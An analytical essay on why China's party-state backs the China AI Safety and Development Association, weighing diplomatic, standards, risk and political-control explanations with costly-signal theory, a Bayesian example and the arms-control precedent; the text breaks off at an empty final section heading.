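# Why the Chinese Communist Party backs an AI safety body: global participation and concern about risk

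## The Chinese AI safety body and the question about it

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its founders launched it in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. In a document they shared there, they asked scientists and governments to agree on early warnings for AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Catastrophic risk here means the risk of very large harm, for example from a biological attack planned with AI or from an AI system that people can no longer control.

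China's party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the government organs it directs, backs a body whose founders speak openly of AI as a threat to human existence. Yet the CCP, which rules China alone, wants AI to spread fast. The government aims to raise adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and new smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that countries coordinate to slow the most advanced work, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering".

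The main study of the body comes from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". Elsewhere the study says, more weakly, that the support "may stem in large part" from such aspirations and less from deep concern about safety.

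Other observers dispute this, though they also disagree with each other. Alex Colville, in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), argues that political control comes first in the Party's idea of AI safety. Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, which the Financial Times ran in English in November 2026, grants that control of information is central to Chinese AI rules but rejects the view that China cares only about protecting the Party. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, goes further in China's defence in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S*, as the title suggests.

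### AI safety institutes and the Chinese version

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body charged with studying and reducing risks from AI, whatever its official name. The British institute has replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Some institutes focus mostly on present harms such as bias and privacy breaches, and others on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose systems. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an IAPS survey from before China had named its own body, divides the work of the British and American institutes into technical research (including safety tests of AI models), safety standards and international cooperation. A typical test checks whether a model would help a novice carry out a cyberattack.

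The British and American governments announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit on the risks of frontier AI that Britain held at Bletchley Park. Britain invited China despite fierce objections, and a Chinese vice minister of science and technology came with a group of academics. China signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. By February 2025, ten jurisdictions had an institute. China was absent when the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, although some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the guesses made at the time about why, none of which has been confirmed: slow bureaucracy, deliberate exclusion by the organisers, or fear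 in Beijing of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

CnAISDA launched three months later with no visible staff or budget of its own. It links eight existing institutions, with Tsinghua University in Beijing as the hub. Its website described its task as "representing China" in dialogue with similar institutions abroad. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who became its public champion, wrote that it had government support. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article by the Carnegie authors in AI Frontiers, reports that an official of China's planning commission has publicly confirmed this. It is less clear which part of the government approved it. Singer and colleagues thought it might have been the planning commission but could not establish this.

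### Who acts for the Party

That gap matters because many party and state bodies have a stake in AI and want different things from it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, is the fullest public account of these bodies. The table below draws on it and on Lee.

| Organ | What it is | Its stake in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo | The CCP's top leadership, under Xi Jinping | Sets the line that the other organs follow |
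| State Council | The cabinet, under Premier Li Qiang | Economic growth through the "AI+" plan to spread AI across industries |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Internet regulator under a Party commission | Control of online content; clears public AI services before launch |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industry ministry | A strong AI industry and the technical standards for it |
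| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Planning commission | Investment, computing infrastructure and fast adoption |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Diplomatic service | China's voice and standing in international AI talks |
| Ministry of State Security | Civilian intelligence service | Espionage, cyber threats and political threats to Party rule |

Lee groups the CAC and the security ministry as organs of "control", and the NDRC and MIIT as organs of "speed". The two sides fear different things. An NDRC planner may worry about growth, but when Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk in September 2026, he began with political security. He warned that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. He called for firmer Party leadership and tighter control of data, but not for slower development.

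By Asia Society's account, the foreign ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other organs, and depends heavily on outside experts. These include a Tsinghua institute whose founding dean, Xue Lan, and honorary dean, Fu Ying, both helped to build CnAISDA. The ministry therefore has an obvious use for a respected expert body it can bring to its growing number of meetings. In July 2026, for example, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports.

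MIIT has its own connection to the body, since two of the eight founding institutions are think tanks under it. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who oversees industry in China, led the country's delegation to the Paris summit as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*.

"The Party's interest" in CnAISDA may therefore be several interests that all happened to favour creating it. Diplomats could have wanted a place in international discussions and the industry ministry a say in standards, while the security organs had no objection. In that case no single motive would explain the decision. But Lee points out that the two camps overlap in practice (MIIT helped to write the rules on labelling AI-made content, for instance) and that all of them answer to the same Party centre. Someone near the top could still have had one clear reason to approve the body.

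### One word for safety and security

The Party's reasons are harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, and Chinese speakers also use it for AI safety in the sense of the Bletchley summit.

The Chinese version of CnAISDA's founding text, for example, uses the phrase *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全) throughout. The English version translates it as "AI safety" in the first proposal, in a passage about a global governance framework, and as "AI security" in the fifth, in a passage about research networks. An English reader might think that the first passage is about models that behave dangerously and the second about protection from hackers and spies.

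Journalists also have to choose between "safety" and "security". *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the minister of state security calling for stronger "AI security" and the CAC guiding an "AI safety framework".

An official who praises *anquan* may therefore be thinking of an AI system that escapes its makers' control, a hacked power grid, or a chatbot that says forbidden things about Taiwan. China Media Project gives an example of how this ambiguity can mislead. In December 2024 Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose English version promised "AI safety and security", and some Western analysts took it as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. Three months later the CAC released standards, also under the heading of *anquan*, that list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the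 top. Ten of the 17 companies behind the pledge had contributed to those standards.

"Safety" in these texts doesn't always mean censorship, either. The Straits Times notes that the framework the CAC guided in September 2024 includes a scenario in which future AI gathers resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. AI safety researchers ordinarily call this loss of control (失控), a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. The only way to tell which meaning applies is to look at which harms a given text lists, and in what order.

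*Anquan* also has political significance. Balancing "development and security" is one of Xi's regular themes, and he repeated it at the Shanghai AI conference of July 2026, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). CnAISDA's name contains the same pair of words, with "development" first in Chinese but "safety" first in English.

### Belief, approval and activity

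In arguments about CnAISDA, people easily confuse three questions that need separate answers: what China's leaders believe about AI, why they approved this particular body, and what the body does.

There are a fair number of public statements from which to judge what Chinese leaders believe about AI risk. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, collects several, including Xi's call in July 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Speeches to foreign guests are partly diplomacy, however, so they are imperfect evidence of belief. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at Carnegie, says that American debate fits each new development into a story about machines that match or exceed human intelligence, and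 that China's political leaders have not adopted that story. 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said in December 2026 that development is the main thing and that mere fears should not restrict it. Gao did accept limits on systems that can change their own goals.

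Carnegie's sentence addresses the narrower question of why the Party approved CnAISDA. A leader who feared loss of control might still have approved it mainly so that China could take part in international discussions, and a leader without that fear might have approved a body full of people who have it. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and one of CnAISDA's leading figures, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if we do nothing "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues regard such experts' concern as authentic, and they also see growing evidence that China's top leaders take catastrophic risk seriously. Neither point contradicts their view of why the Party backed the body.

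In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai on frontier AI testing and safety standards, with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants (Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*, 2026). Such work may reduce risk even if the Party allowed it for purely diplomatic reasons. A quiet year at CnAISDA would not prove that leaders are unconcerned, because they can give safety work to other bodies. For example, CnAISDA had no visible role in the CAC's joint guidelines of May 2026 on AI agents, which require developers to be able to block and recover from improper behaviour.

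### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The State Council's AI development plan promises an active Chinese part in global AI governance | DigiChina |
| 2021 | The science ministry publishes ethical norms that include keeping AI under human control | Singer and colleagues |
| May 2023 | Chinese scientists join a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Singer and colleagues |
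| October 2023 | China launches its Global AI Governance Initiative | Asia Society |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration; Britain and the United States announce the first AISIs | Singer and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Chinese and American officials hold their governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva | Asia Society |
| July 2024 | The CCP's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting, sets the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system | Singer and colleagues |
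| September 2024 | China releases the first AI Safety Governance Framework | The Straits Times |
| November 2024 | The international network of AISIs meets for the first time, without China as a member | DigiChina |
| December 2024 | Seventeen Chinese companies sign safety commitments | AI Frontiers |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Institute for AI International Governance |
| April 2025 | The Politburo holds a study session on AI | Singer and colleagues |
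| July 2025 | Premier Li Qiang announces support for a World AI Cooperation Organization | AI Frontiers |
| September 2025 | China releases version 2.0 of the framework | Asia Society |
| May 2026 | Xi and President Trump agree in Beijing on a new AI dialogue | Asia Society |
| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries found WAICO in Shanghai | China Economic Review |
| September 2026 | A new AI safety framework and a frontier risk report linked to the CAC appear | Sacks |
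| September 2026 | China and the United States agree on a channel for AI incidents | Lee |
| November 2026 | Leaders from Beijing and Washington meet in Shenzhen | Sacks |
| December 2026 | Gao Wen rejects limits on AI development based on fear alone | 72news.ru |

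## The competing explanations and what each predicts

Observers have suggested five reasons why the Party approved CnAISDA. Its leaders may have wanted a place in global discussions, a say over technical standards, protection from catastrophic harm, or tighter control over information and society. Or a group of well-connected experts may have wanted the body, and the leaders agreed because it required very little of them.

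### Five explanations

The timing of the launch favours the participation explanation, on which the Party backs the body to gain a seat, status and allies. During 2024 governments with AI safety institutes were forming a network, and China had no institute that could join. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* reports that in July Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, publicly urged China to set one up so that it could take part. CnAISDA launched seven months later. DigiChina described the launch as a move to take a seat at the table, and Singer and colleagues came to a similar view. Status has also long been an aim of Chinese AI policy. In a later article for China Media Project, Colville points out that the State Council's 2017 plan put international standing first among the benefits of AI, ahead of security and growth.

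A government that wants a larger part in global discussions can also build its own institutions. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) call this "competitive regime creation", in which states unhappy with existing institutions build new ones to contest the existing rules. They class the network of safety institutes as a body that admits members by shared values, and WAICO as one open to any state. China could try to enter the network through CnAISDA while building WAICO.

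Supporters of the standards explanation think a seat is valuable mainly because its holder can help write the rules. A test of whether a model is safe enough to sell also determines which companies can sell, and a Chinese company would rather face a test that Chinese engineers helped design. Colville quotes an official expert commentary that says China's AI safety framework will "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China makes a related argument in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the July 2026 Shanghai AI conference. She sees WAICO partly as a way to get developing countries to build on Chinese technology. Both arguments are about China's AI diplomacy in general. Applying them to CnAISDA requires a further inference, but a small one, because two of its founding institutions are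 think tanks under the industry ministry.

The risk explanation is that leaders back the body because they fear catastrophic harm, and Tse and MIRI come closest to it. One piece of evidence comes from a text written for the Party itself. As ChinaTalk pointed out, the Third Plenum's 2024 call for AI oversight appeared in a section on large-scale threats to public safety, such as natural disasters, rather than one on censorship or industry. The obvious objection is that frightened leaders would surely have built something stronger than CnAISDA. A defender can answer that an AI system that escaped control in California would endanger Shanghai too. Leaders who feared this would need a channel to foreign laboratories and governments, and could leave domestic testing to organs that already had the staff and powers.

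The risk explanation also has a timing problem. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in the same forum that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models (large general models that other products run on) as a distant concern while their own models lagged. In Lu's view, their public posture shifted as Chinese models approached the frontier, though it remains to be seen how far this is opportunism. If Lu is right, even real alarm in 2026 is weak evidence of why CnAISDA was approved around the start of 2025.

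According to the political-control explanation, the Party's safety concern is mainly about information, social order and its own rule. Colville is its main advocate. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, gives it some support by noting that "controllability" in Chinese AI policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The explanation fits many Chinese AI rules well but fits CnAISDA rather badly, because sending scientists to Paris to discuss threats to human existence does not help the Party censor information. The best reply is that foreign respect helps censorship indirectly. Colville argues that China's AI diplomacy supports its doctrine of non-interference and a model that puts national objectives before individual freedoms. If a respected safety body makes other countries more comfortable with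 Chinese AI regulation, they may accept the political rules that come with it.

The fifth explanation concerns policy entrepreneurs, people who use expertise and connections to move an idea into government policy. Singer and colleagues' title credits some of China's top AI thinkers with building the institute. Among them were Yao, Fu Ying and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. They asked very little of the government, which didn't have to create an agency or take work away from a ministry. As AI Frontiers observes, it also didn't have to choose among institutions with overlapping claims to expertise, because the founders put them all under one umbrella. Geopolitechs suggested at the time that the loose structure might mean Beijing had not yet decided on its approach to AI safety. On this view, the Party may have given the institute less thought than people looking for its motive assume.

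Most of these explanations can be true together. The fifth explains who pushed for the body but not why anyone agreed to it. Singer and colleagues combine it with the first, arguing that concerned experts built the body and a government that wanted to take part in global discussions let them. Wanting to participate is also compatible with wanting to shape standards, since a country has to join the discussions before it can influence the rules. A leader can also fear both runaway AI systems and viral fake videos.

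The explanations differ only over which motive was decisive, and two counterfactual questions help distinguish them. Would Beijing have approved CnAISDA if no other country had had a safety institute? Would it have done so if its leaders had thought loss of control was a fantasy? If the participation explanation is right, the answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. If the answer to both is no, then both motives were necessary, a possibility that is often missing from the debate.

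### What one should observe

The table lists what an observer should expect to find if each explanation names the main reason.

| Explanation | Mandate and budget | Texts for domestic readers | When safety and influence conflict | Rules at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Work directed abroad; a small budget; most activity around summits | Emphasis on China's voice and standing | Influence wins | No change that traces back to the body |
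| Standards | Places on standards committees; money for test methods | Emphasis on compliance, exports and market share | Support for tests that Chinese products can pass | Domestic standards designed for use abroad |
| Risk | Testing powers, or close ties to an organ that has them; a growing budget | Warnings about loss of control and AI-assisted weapons, with tasks for officials | Safety wins at least sometimes, at a visible price | Binding limits on dangerous capabilities |
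| Political control | Supervision by the internet regulator or security organs | Political security and public opinion come first | Control of information comes before both | Strict on political content, lax on knowledge about weapons |
| Policy entrepreneurs | Staff and money from the founders' own institutions | Many mentions by the founders, few by senior leaders | Founders object and officials carry on | No change unless the founders win a separate argument |

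CnAISDA's mandate and budget do not clearly separate the explanations. A government seeking a seat in international AI discussions would be expected to create a thinly resourced body that works mainly abroad, but so would one humouring its experts. Such a body is also compatible with leaders being concerned about risk and having other organs do the testing at home. AI Frontiers rightly says that if CnAISDA took on more domestic work, this would be stronger evidence that leaders care about frontier risk. Finding no such work is weaker evidence that they don't.

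Conflicts between safety and influence should be more informative, but they are rare and usually open to more than one interpretation. Open models are the best current example. Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, which wins users around the world, but nobody can recall a model if it turns out to help people build weapons. Colville treats this as the clearest test of Beijing's priorities, and notes that Xi promised in November 2025 to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries. Xi repeated the commitment in July 2026, when Schaefer described the popularity of these models as a once-in-a-generation chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

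If Beijing reversed course and restricted downloads, that alone would not prove concern about safety, though it would be expensive and many observers would take it as proof. Arcesati, commenting on media reports that restrictions might be coming, says it is unclear whether the idea stems from worry about misbehaving models or about technology leaking abroad. Limits on models that had failed a bioweapons test would suggest the first worry, while limits on whatever foreign competitors most wanted to copy would suggest the second.

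### Costly signals

The theory behind this reasoning comes from economics and the study of war. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, contrasted talk, which can require little sacrifice, with moves, which can involve a visible sacrifice or remove some of a player's own options. A general who promises to stand and fight may be bluffing. If he burns the bridge behind his army, the enemy has much better reason to believe him, because he can no longer retreat.

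The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government *sinks costs* when it spends money up front that it can't get back, for example by building up its forces. It *ties its hands* when it does something that is easy now but would be damaging to go back on, such as making a public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking.

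A costly signal is an act that reveals a motive because an actor without that motive would not find it worthwhile. Let *c* be what a government gives up by acting, *r* what the act is worth to a government that fears catastrophic risk, and *n* what it is worth to a government that doesn't. The act separates the two governments only if *n* < *c* < *r*. If *c* is lower than both *n* and *r*, both governments will act, and an observer cannot tell which one fears catastrophic risk. For example, both would sign a declaration that requires them to give up almost nothing and brings some prestige.

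As far as outsiders can tell, launching CnAISDA took little effort. Existing institutions adopted a common name, and China gained a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. A government worried about AI risk would take such an easy step, and so would one seeking international influence, so the launch fits both explanations and doesn't show that the Party was insincere.

The founding document's language about existential risk may have slightly limited what CnAISDA's founders can do later. Clark and Pratt (2023) studied how the designers of new international agreements borrow wording from established liberal institutions, a practice they call emulation. The borrowed wording signals that the new institution doesn't threaten the existing order, and it also reduces the designers' later freedom. CnAISDA's founders likewise used the vocabulary of foreign safety institutes, and foreign scientists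 can now quote it back to them. But unlike a treaty, the founding document isn't binding, so the loss of freedom is small.

Even a large expense is weak evidence that the Party worries about catastrophic risk if another motive would also justify it. Chinese companies must clear public AI services with the internet regulator before launch, which takes time and money. A Party that cared only about political speech would impose the same requirement. The requirement is good evidence that the Party takes some concern about AI seriously, but not that the concern is loss of control. A rule that delayed a politically obedient model because the model gave too much help with pathogens would be much better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk.

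### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying the starting odds between two explanations by a likelihood ratio for each observation. This ratio is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The probabilities in this example are invented for illustration.

This example assumes that the main motive is either participation or concern about risk, and that the two are equally likely at first. It also assumes that the probability of the body having no domestic testing role is 0.9 if the main motive is participation and 0.4 if it is risk. Learning that the body has no such role would make the odds 2.25 to 1 (0.9 / 0.4) in favor of participation, raising its probability from 50% to about 69%.

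Then suppose that a Party text for domestic readers warns of loss of control. Give this a probability of 0.3 under participation, since leaders who mainly want a seat abroad have little reason to warn their own officials, and 0.7 under risk. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying the two ratios gives

2.25 × 0.43 ≈ 0.96,

which puts the probability of participation at about 49%. The two observations nearly cancel, and the observer is back almost exactly where they started. Someone who had looked only at the body's design would have come away fairly confident of participation, and someone who had read only Party texts fairly confident of risk.

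Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, once we know the true motive, learning of one observation would not change how strongly we expect the other. That is doubtful here, because leaders who feared loss of control might well tell the ministries and the internet regulator to deal with it. That decision would both produce a domestic text with a warning in it and leave CnAISDA without a testing role. Once we have seen the text, the missing role is therefore less surprising under the risk explanation, with a probability of perhaps 0.6 instead of 0.4. Its ratio drops to 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, the product to about 0.64, and the probability of the participation explanation to 39%.

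Counting repeated evidence as new is a different and probably more common error. An analyst who finds three Party texts that warn of loss of control might multiply the odds of participation by 0.43 three times, which lowers its probability to about 15%. If two of the texts repeat a phrase from the first, as lower officials in China often do with the leader's words, they add almost nothing, and the correct figure is still the 49% reached after the first text. Foreign commentary has the same problem when several articles rest on one set of interviews.

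The result also depends on the invented figures. Someone who believes worried leaders would almost always have put testing elsewhere should give the first observation a ratio close to 1. Much of the disagreement about CnAISDA is over numbers like these, which people seldom write down.

### The arms control precedent

China has joined international bodies on dangerous technology before, and scholars have had longer to study why. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined why China, a rising power with a tradition of hard-headed realism, joined security institutions between 1980 and 2000 that did not increase its relative power and might restrict it. He drew on more than 120 interviews with Chinese, North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners, according to a French review of the book, also titled *Social States* (Ambrosetti, 2010).

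Johnston's answer was socialisation, the process by which newcomers to a group take on its ways. He divided it into three mechanisms:

- *Mimicry* is copying by a newcomer who doesn't yet know the rules. After China joined the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, around 1980, its officials copied the working methods of other delegations. They learned to write working papers and to argue technically instead of making speeches.
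- *Social influence* is a response to praise and blame. The newcomer goes along with the group to protect its status, without necessarily agreeing. Johnston used it to explain why China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and accepted tighter rules on landmines in 1996.
- *Persuasion* is a real change of mind about how the world works or what is right. Johnston's case was the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security dialogue that, he argued, convinced some Chinese officials that cooperative security was possible.

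The test ban is the most useful of these cases for judging motives, because signing required China to give something up. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), call it the first time China agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. China's military and nuclear scientists had deep reservations. China kept testing during the negotiations, which ran from January 1994 to August 1996. After France's last test in January 1996, it was the only country still doing so. Non-Western states joined in criticizing the tests, which hurt a government that had presented itself for decades as a champion of disarmament and the developing world. Protesters gathered at Chinese embassies in Central Asia. China tested for the last time in July 1996, announced a moratorium that it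 described partly as "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states", and signed the treaty in September, on the first day it could.

According to Johnston, Chinese diplomats looked for compromises that would spare the country this disapproval and preserve its image as a responsible great power, but these compromises disadvantaged the army. Gill and Medeiros also treat image as a major motive, along with some possible long-term gains for Chinese security.

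China gave up less by signing the test ban treaty than it might seem, however. It already had what *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic report on Stanford University's website, calls an effective nuclear force for self-defence, and it had finished a last series of tests. It had also insisted that the treaty take effect only once every state capable of testing had joined, which has still not happened. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but never ratified it, according to *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, a 2026 article in The Loop on an American allegation that China tested in 2020. The best evidence that China gave up something by signing is that its own weapons community objected.

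The changes inside the foreign ministry after 1980 matter more for CnAISDA. The Geneva talks became faster and more complicated, and China needed people who could follow them. A group of arms control specialists formed in the ministry and competed with the army and the nuclear weapons establishment. Because they understood the negotiations, they came to lead the coordination between ministries. By 1997 the foreign ministry had a department for arms control. These officials' careers now depended on China staying in the talks, and they lobbied for it to do so. A government that joins a body for appearances can thus end up with officials who take the subject seriously and whose advice it needs.

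CnAISDA could have a similar effect, but its leading scientists were worried about catastrophic risk before it existed, so the people whose views might change are the diplomats and planners who travel and prepare papers with them. Years of detailed treaty negotiations also made the arms controllers indispensable, whereas AI diplomacy has so far consisted mostly of summits and declarations. China signed the test ban sixteen years after it joined the Conference on Disarmament, and CnAISDA is less than two years old.

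If such a change occurred, it would make the government's motive harder to infer. Officials who spoke with conviction about loss of control in 2026 might have learned to do so through meetings their government had joined for status, in which case their conviction would not explain why it joined.

### Objections to Johnston

Material pressure could explain part of what Johnston attributes to status. Japan suspended its grant aid after China's test of May 1995 and froze grants for the rest of that year. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts think China called off an autumn test partly to avoid losing more. But Japan kept its much larger programme of soft loans in place, so the financial threat was limited. Ambrosetti argues more broadly that Johnston separates reputation from material power too sharply. Officials can use a good international reputation to obtain money and authority at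 home, and powerful states help decide whom the world condemns.

Persuasion is the hardest mechanism to prove, because a diplomat who has changed his mind sounds the same as one who has learned what to say, and Johnston relied partly on official statements and media coverage. Ambrosetti thinks Johnston never quite rules out a simpler explanation of the ASEAN case, that China was looking for regional partners against American pressure. The main difficulty in interpreting Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk is likewise telling whether they believe what they say.

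Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, objects that Johnston's interviews were all anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, and that Chinese security policy is secretive, a limit Johnston admits. Olson also objects that the book follows only China's socialisation and ignores how the other participants may have changed. With AI, the influence could run both ways, since China now brings strong models and its own organisation to the discussion.

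Johnston discusses two cases in which shame failed. China refused to sign the Ottawa Treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and it resisted criticism of its human rights record. These cases limit his theory more than they refute it.

The Ottawa negotiators worked outside the usual diplomatic forums, under loud pressure from campaign groups. Ambrosetti finds Johnston's account of why such reproaches did not move Beijing very illuminating. Disapproval seems to have worked when it came from states whose esteem China valued, in a forum it accepted, on a matter that did not affect the Party's rule. Foreign pressure over AI might change Beijing's position on tests for bioweapons knowledge but fail on anything to do with political speech.

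### One-party rule and the evidence

Outsiders don't know how the Party discussed CnAISDA, or whether senior leaders discussed it at all. In a democracy, budget lines, parliamentary questions and the memoirs of retired officials eventually provide some record. China publishes much less. A document or budget that observers can't find may not exist or may be secret, so failing to find it is weak evidence. In the terms of the worked example, secrecy pushes the likelihood ratio of that failure towards 1.

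Weak outside checks make promises less informative as well. In Fearon's account, a pledge ties a leader's hands only if an audience can punish him for breaking it, and Chinese voters, courts and newspapers can't do this to Xi. Jessica Weeks argued in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that elites in many one-party states can punish their leaders, which would give such pledges some force. Her argument is less reassuring in Xi's case because he has so much power over the elite. Money, staff and enforcement therefore deserve more weight than pledges in China's case.

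Central direction can make official statements stronger evidence, because ministries and companies may act on them. Sacks, who attended the Shanghai conference of July 2026, describes officials using careful language on stage that companies would interpret as guidance. When Xi tells officials to prevent loss of control, ministries and companies may change their plans, which might not happen after a similar line in a Western politician's speech. But local officials don't always follow central policy. Colville recalls that provincial governments constantly flouted environmental rules in the 1990s and 2000s for the sake of growth. Lax enforcement of an AI safety rule could likewise mean that leaders don't care, or that they care but local officials have other priorities.

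Democratic governments had mixed motives for their institutes too. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British one, said in 2023 that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of global AI safety regulation, an ambition for status as much as for safety. When the American government renamed its institute in 2025, it told the new centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Other countries also use loose networks, and AI Frontiers compares CnAISDA's structure to those of the Canadian and French institutes. But Britain also gave the taskforce that became its institute an initial £100 million and hired specialists to test frontier models. It could have had most of the prestige for far less, which suggests that prestige was not its only motive.

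## The body's design, resources and activities

CnAISDA's founders chose a much cheaper approach than Britain's, relying on eight existing institutions. The table draws on Singer and colleagues, IAPS and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

| Member | Type | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | The network's address and phone number; Andrew Yao's computer science institute, Xue Lan's governance institute and Fu Ying's security centre |
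| Peking University | University | Academic research |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi's work on brain-inspired AI, ethics and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | Model tests, a large annual conference and a close role in joint warnings by Chinese and Western scientists |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Model tests and technical safety research |
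| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory under Yao | Research on how AI agents behave in crises such as wars and pandemics |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under MIIT | Model tests, standards and policy advice |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under MIIT | Industrial research and support for trade bodies |

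CCID has little connection to AI. It does research for the government, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and has a branch that works with the military industry. Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising member of CnAISDA. They guess that it may do the same administrative work for CnAISDA as it does for trade associations, or that it may represent industry among the safety specialists.

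The second guess looks slightly more likely because CCID's head, Zhang Li, later took part in CnAISDA's first large event in Shanghai. If CCID is there for industry, its membership fits the standards explanation and is hard to explain if fear of catastrophe alone produced the body. But the industry ministry may simply have wanted a second seat.

As DigiChina noticed, the founders also left out the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs. It was an obvious candidate because it works as a kind of safety institute for the city of Beijing and appears to test Chinese models, which makes it closer to the British design than CnAISDA is.

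### Government support and money

Fu (2025), in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, described CnAISDA as "established with government support", and the organisers of the Paris launch used nearly the same words. Five months later, in July 2025, Huo Fupeng told a Shanghai audience that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Huo directs a centre for innovation at the NDRC, the planning commission. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), an account of that year's Shanghai conference, calls his statement the first public confirmation by an official. It makes the NDRC a somewhat likelier sponsor, though Huo could have been describing another organ's decision.

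Neither Fu nor Huo mentioned money, and AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA still had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025. The government backs CnAISDA and could have given it a secret grant, but there is no public evidence that it funds the body directly. It does help to fund several of the members, so the state presumably paid for a CAICT vice president to fly to Paris and speak at the launch.

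Britain's institute, by comparison, had an annual budget of £50 million (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to figures Singer and colleagues gave in 2025. An estimate of how much safety work China can do should also count the researchers at CnAISDA's members, several of whom test models for a living. But those researchers would have had their jobs anyway, so only the extra spending matters in judging the Party's motive for approving CnAISDA. As far as outsiders can see, that spending was close to nothing.

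The body's legal status is just as unclear. DigiChina saw no sign that it was a formal government office, and the trade publication MLex, in *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit*, called it "semi-governmental". No one had announced a director. Singer and colleagues suggest that Yao, Xue and Fu could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA creates one. Without a legal form of its own, CnAISDA probably couldn't sign a testing agreement with a foreign institute, so one of its members would have to sign instead.

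### What the design suggests

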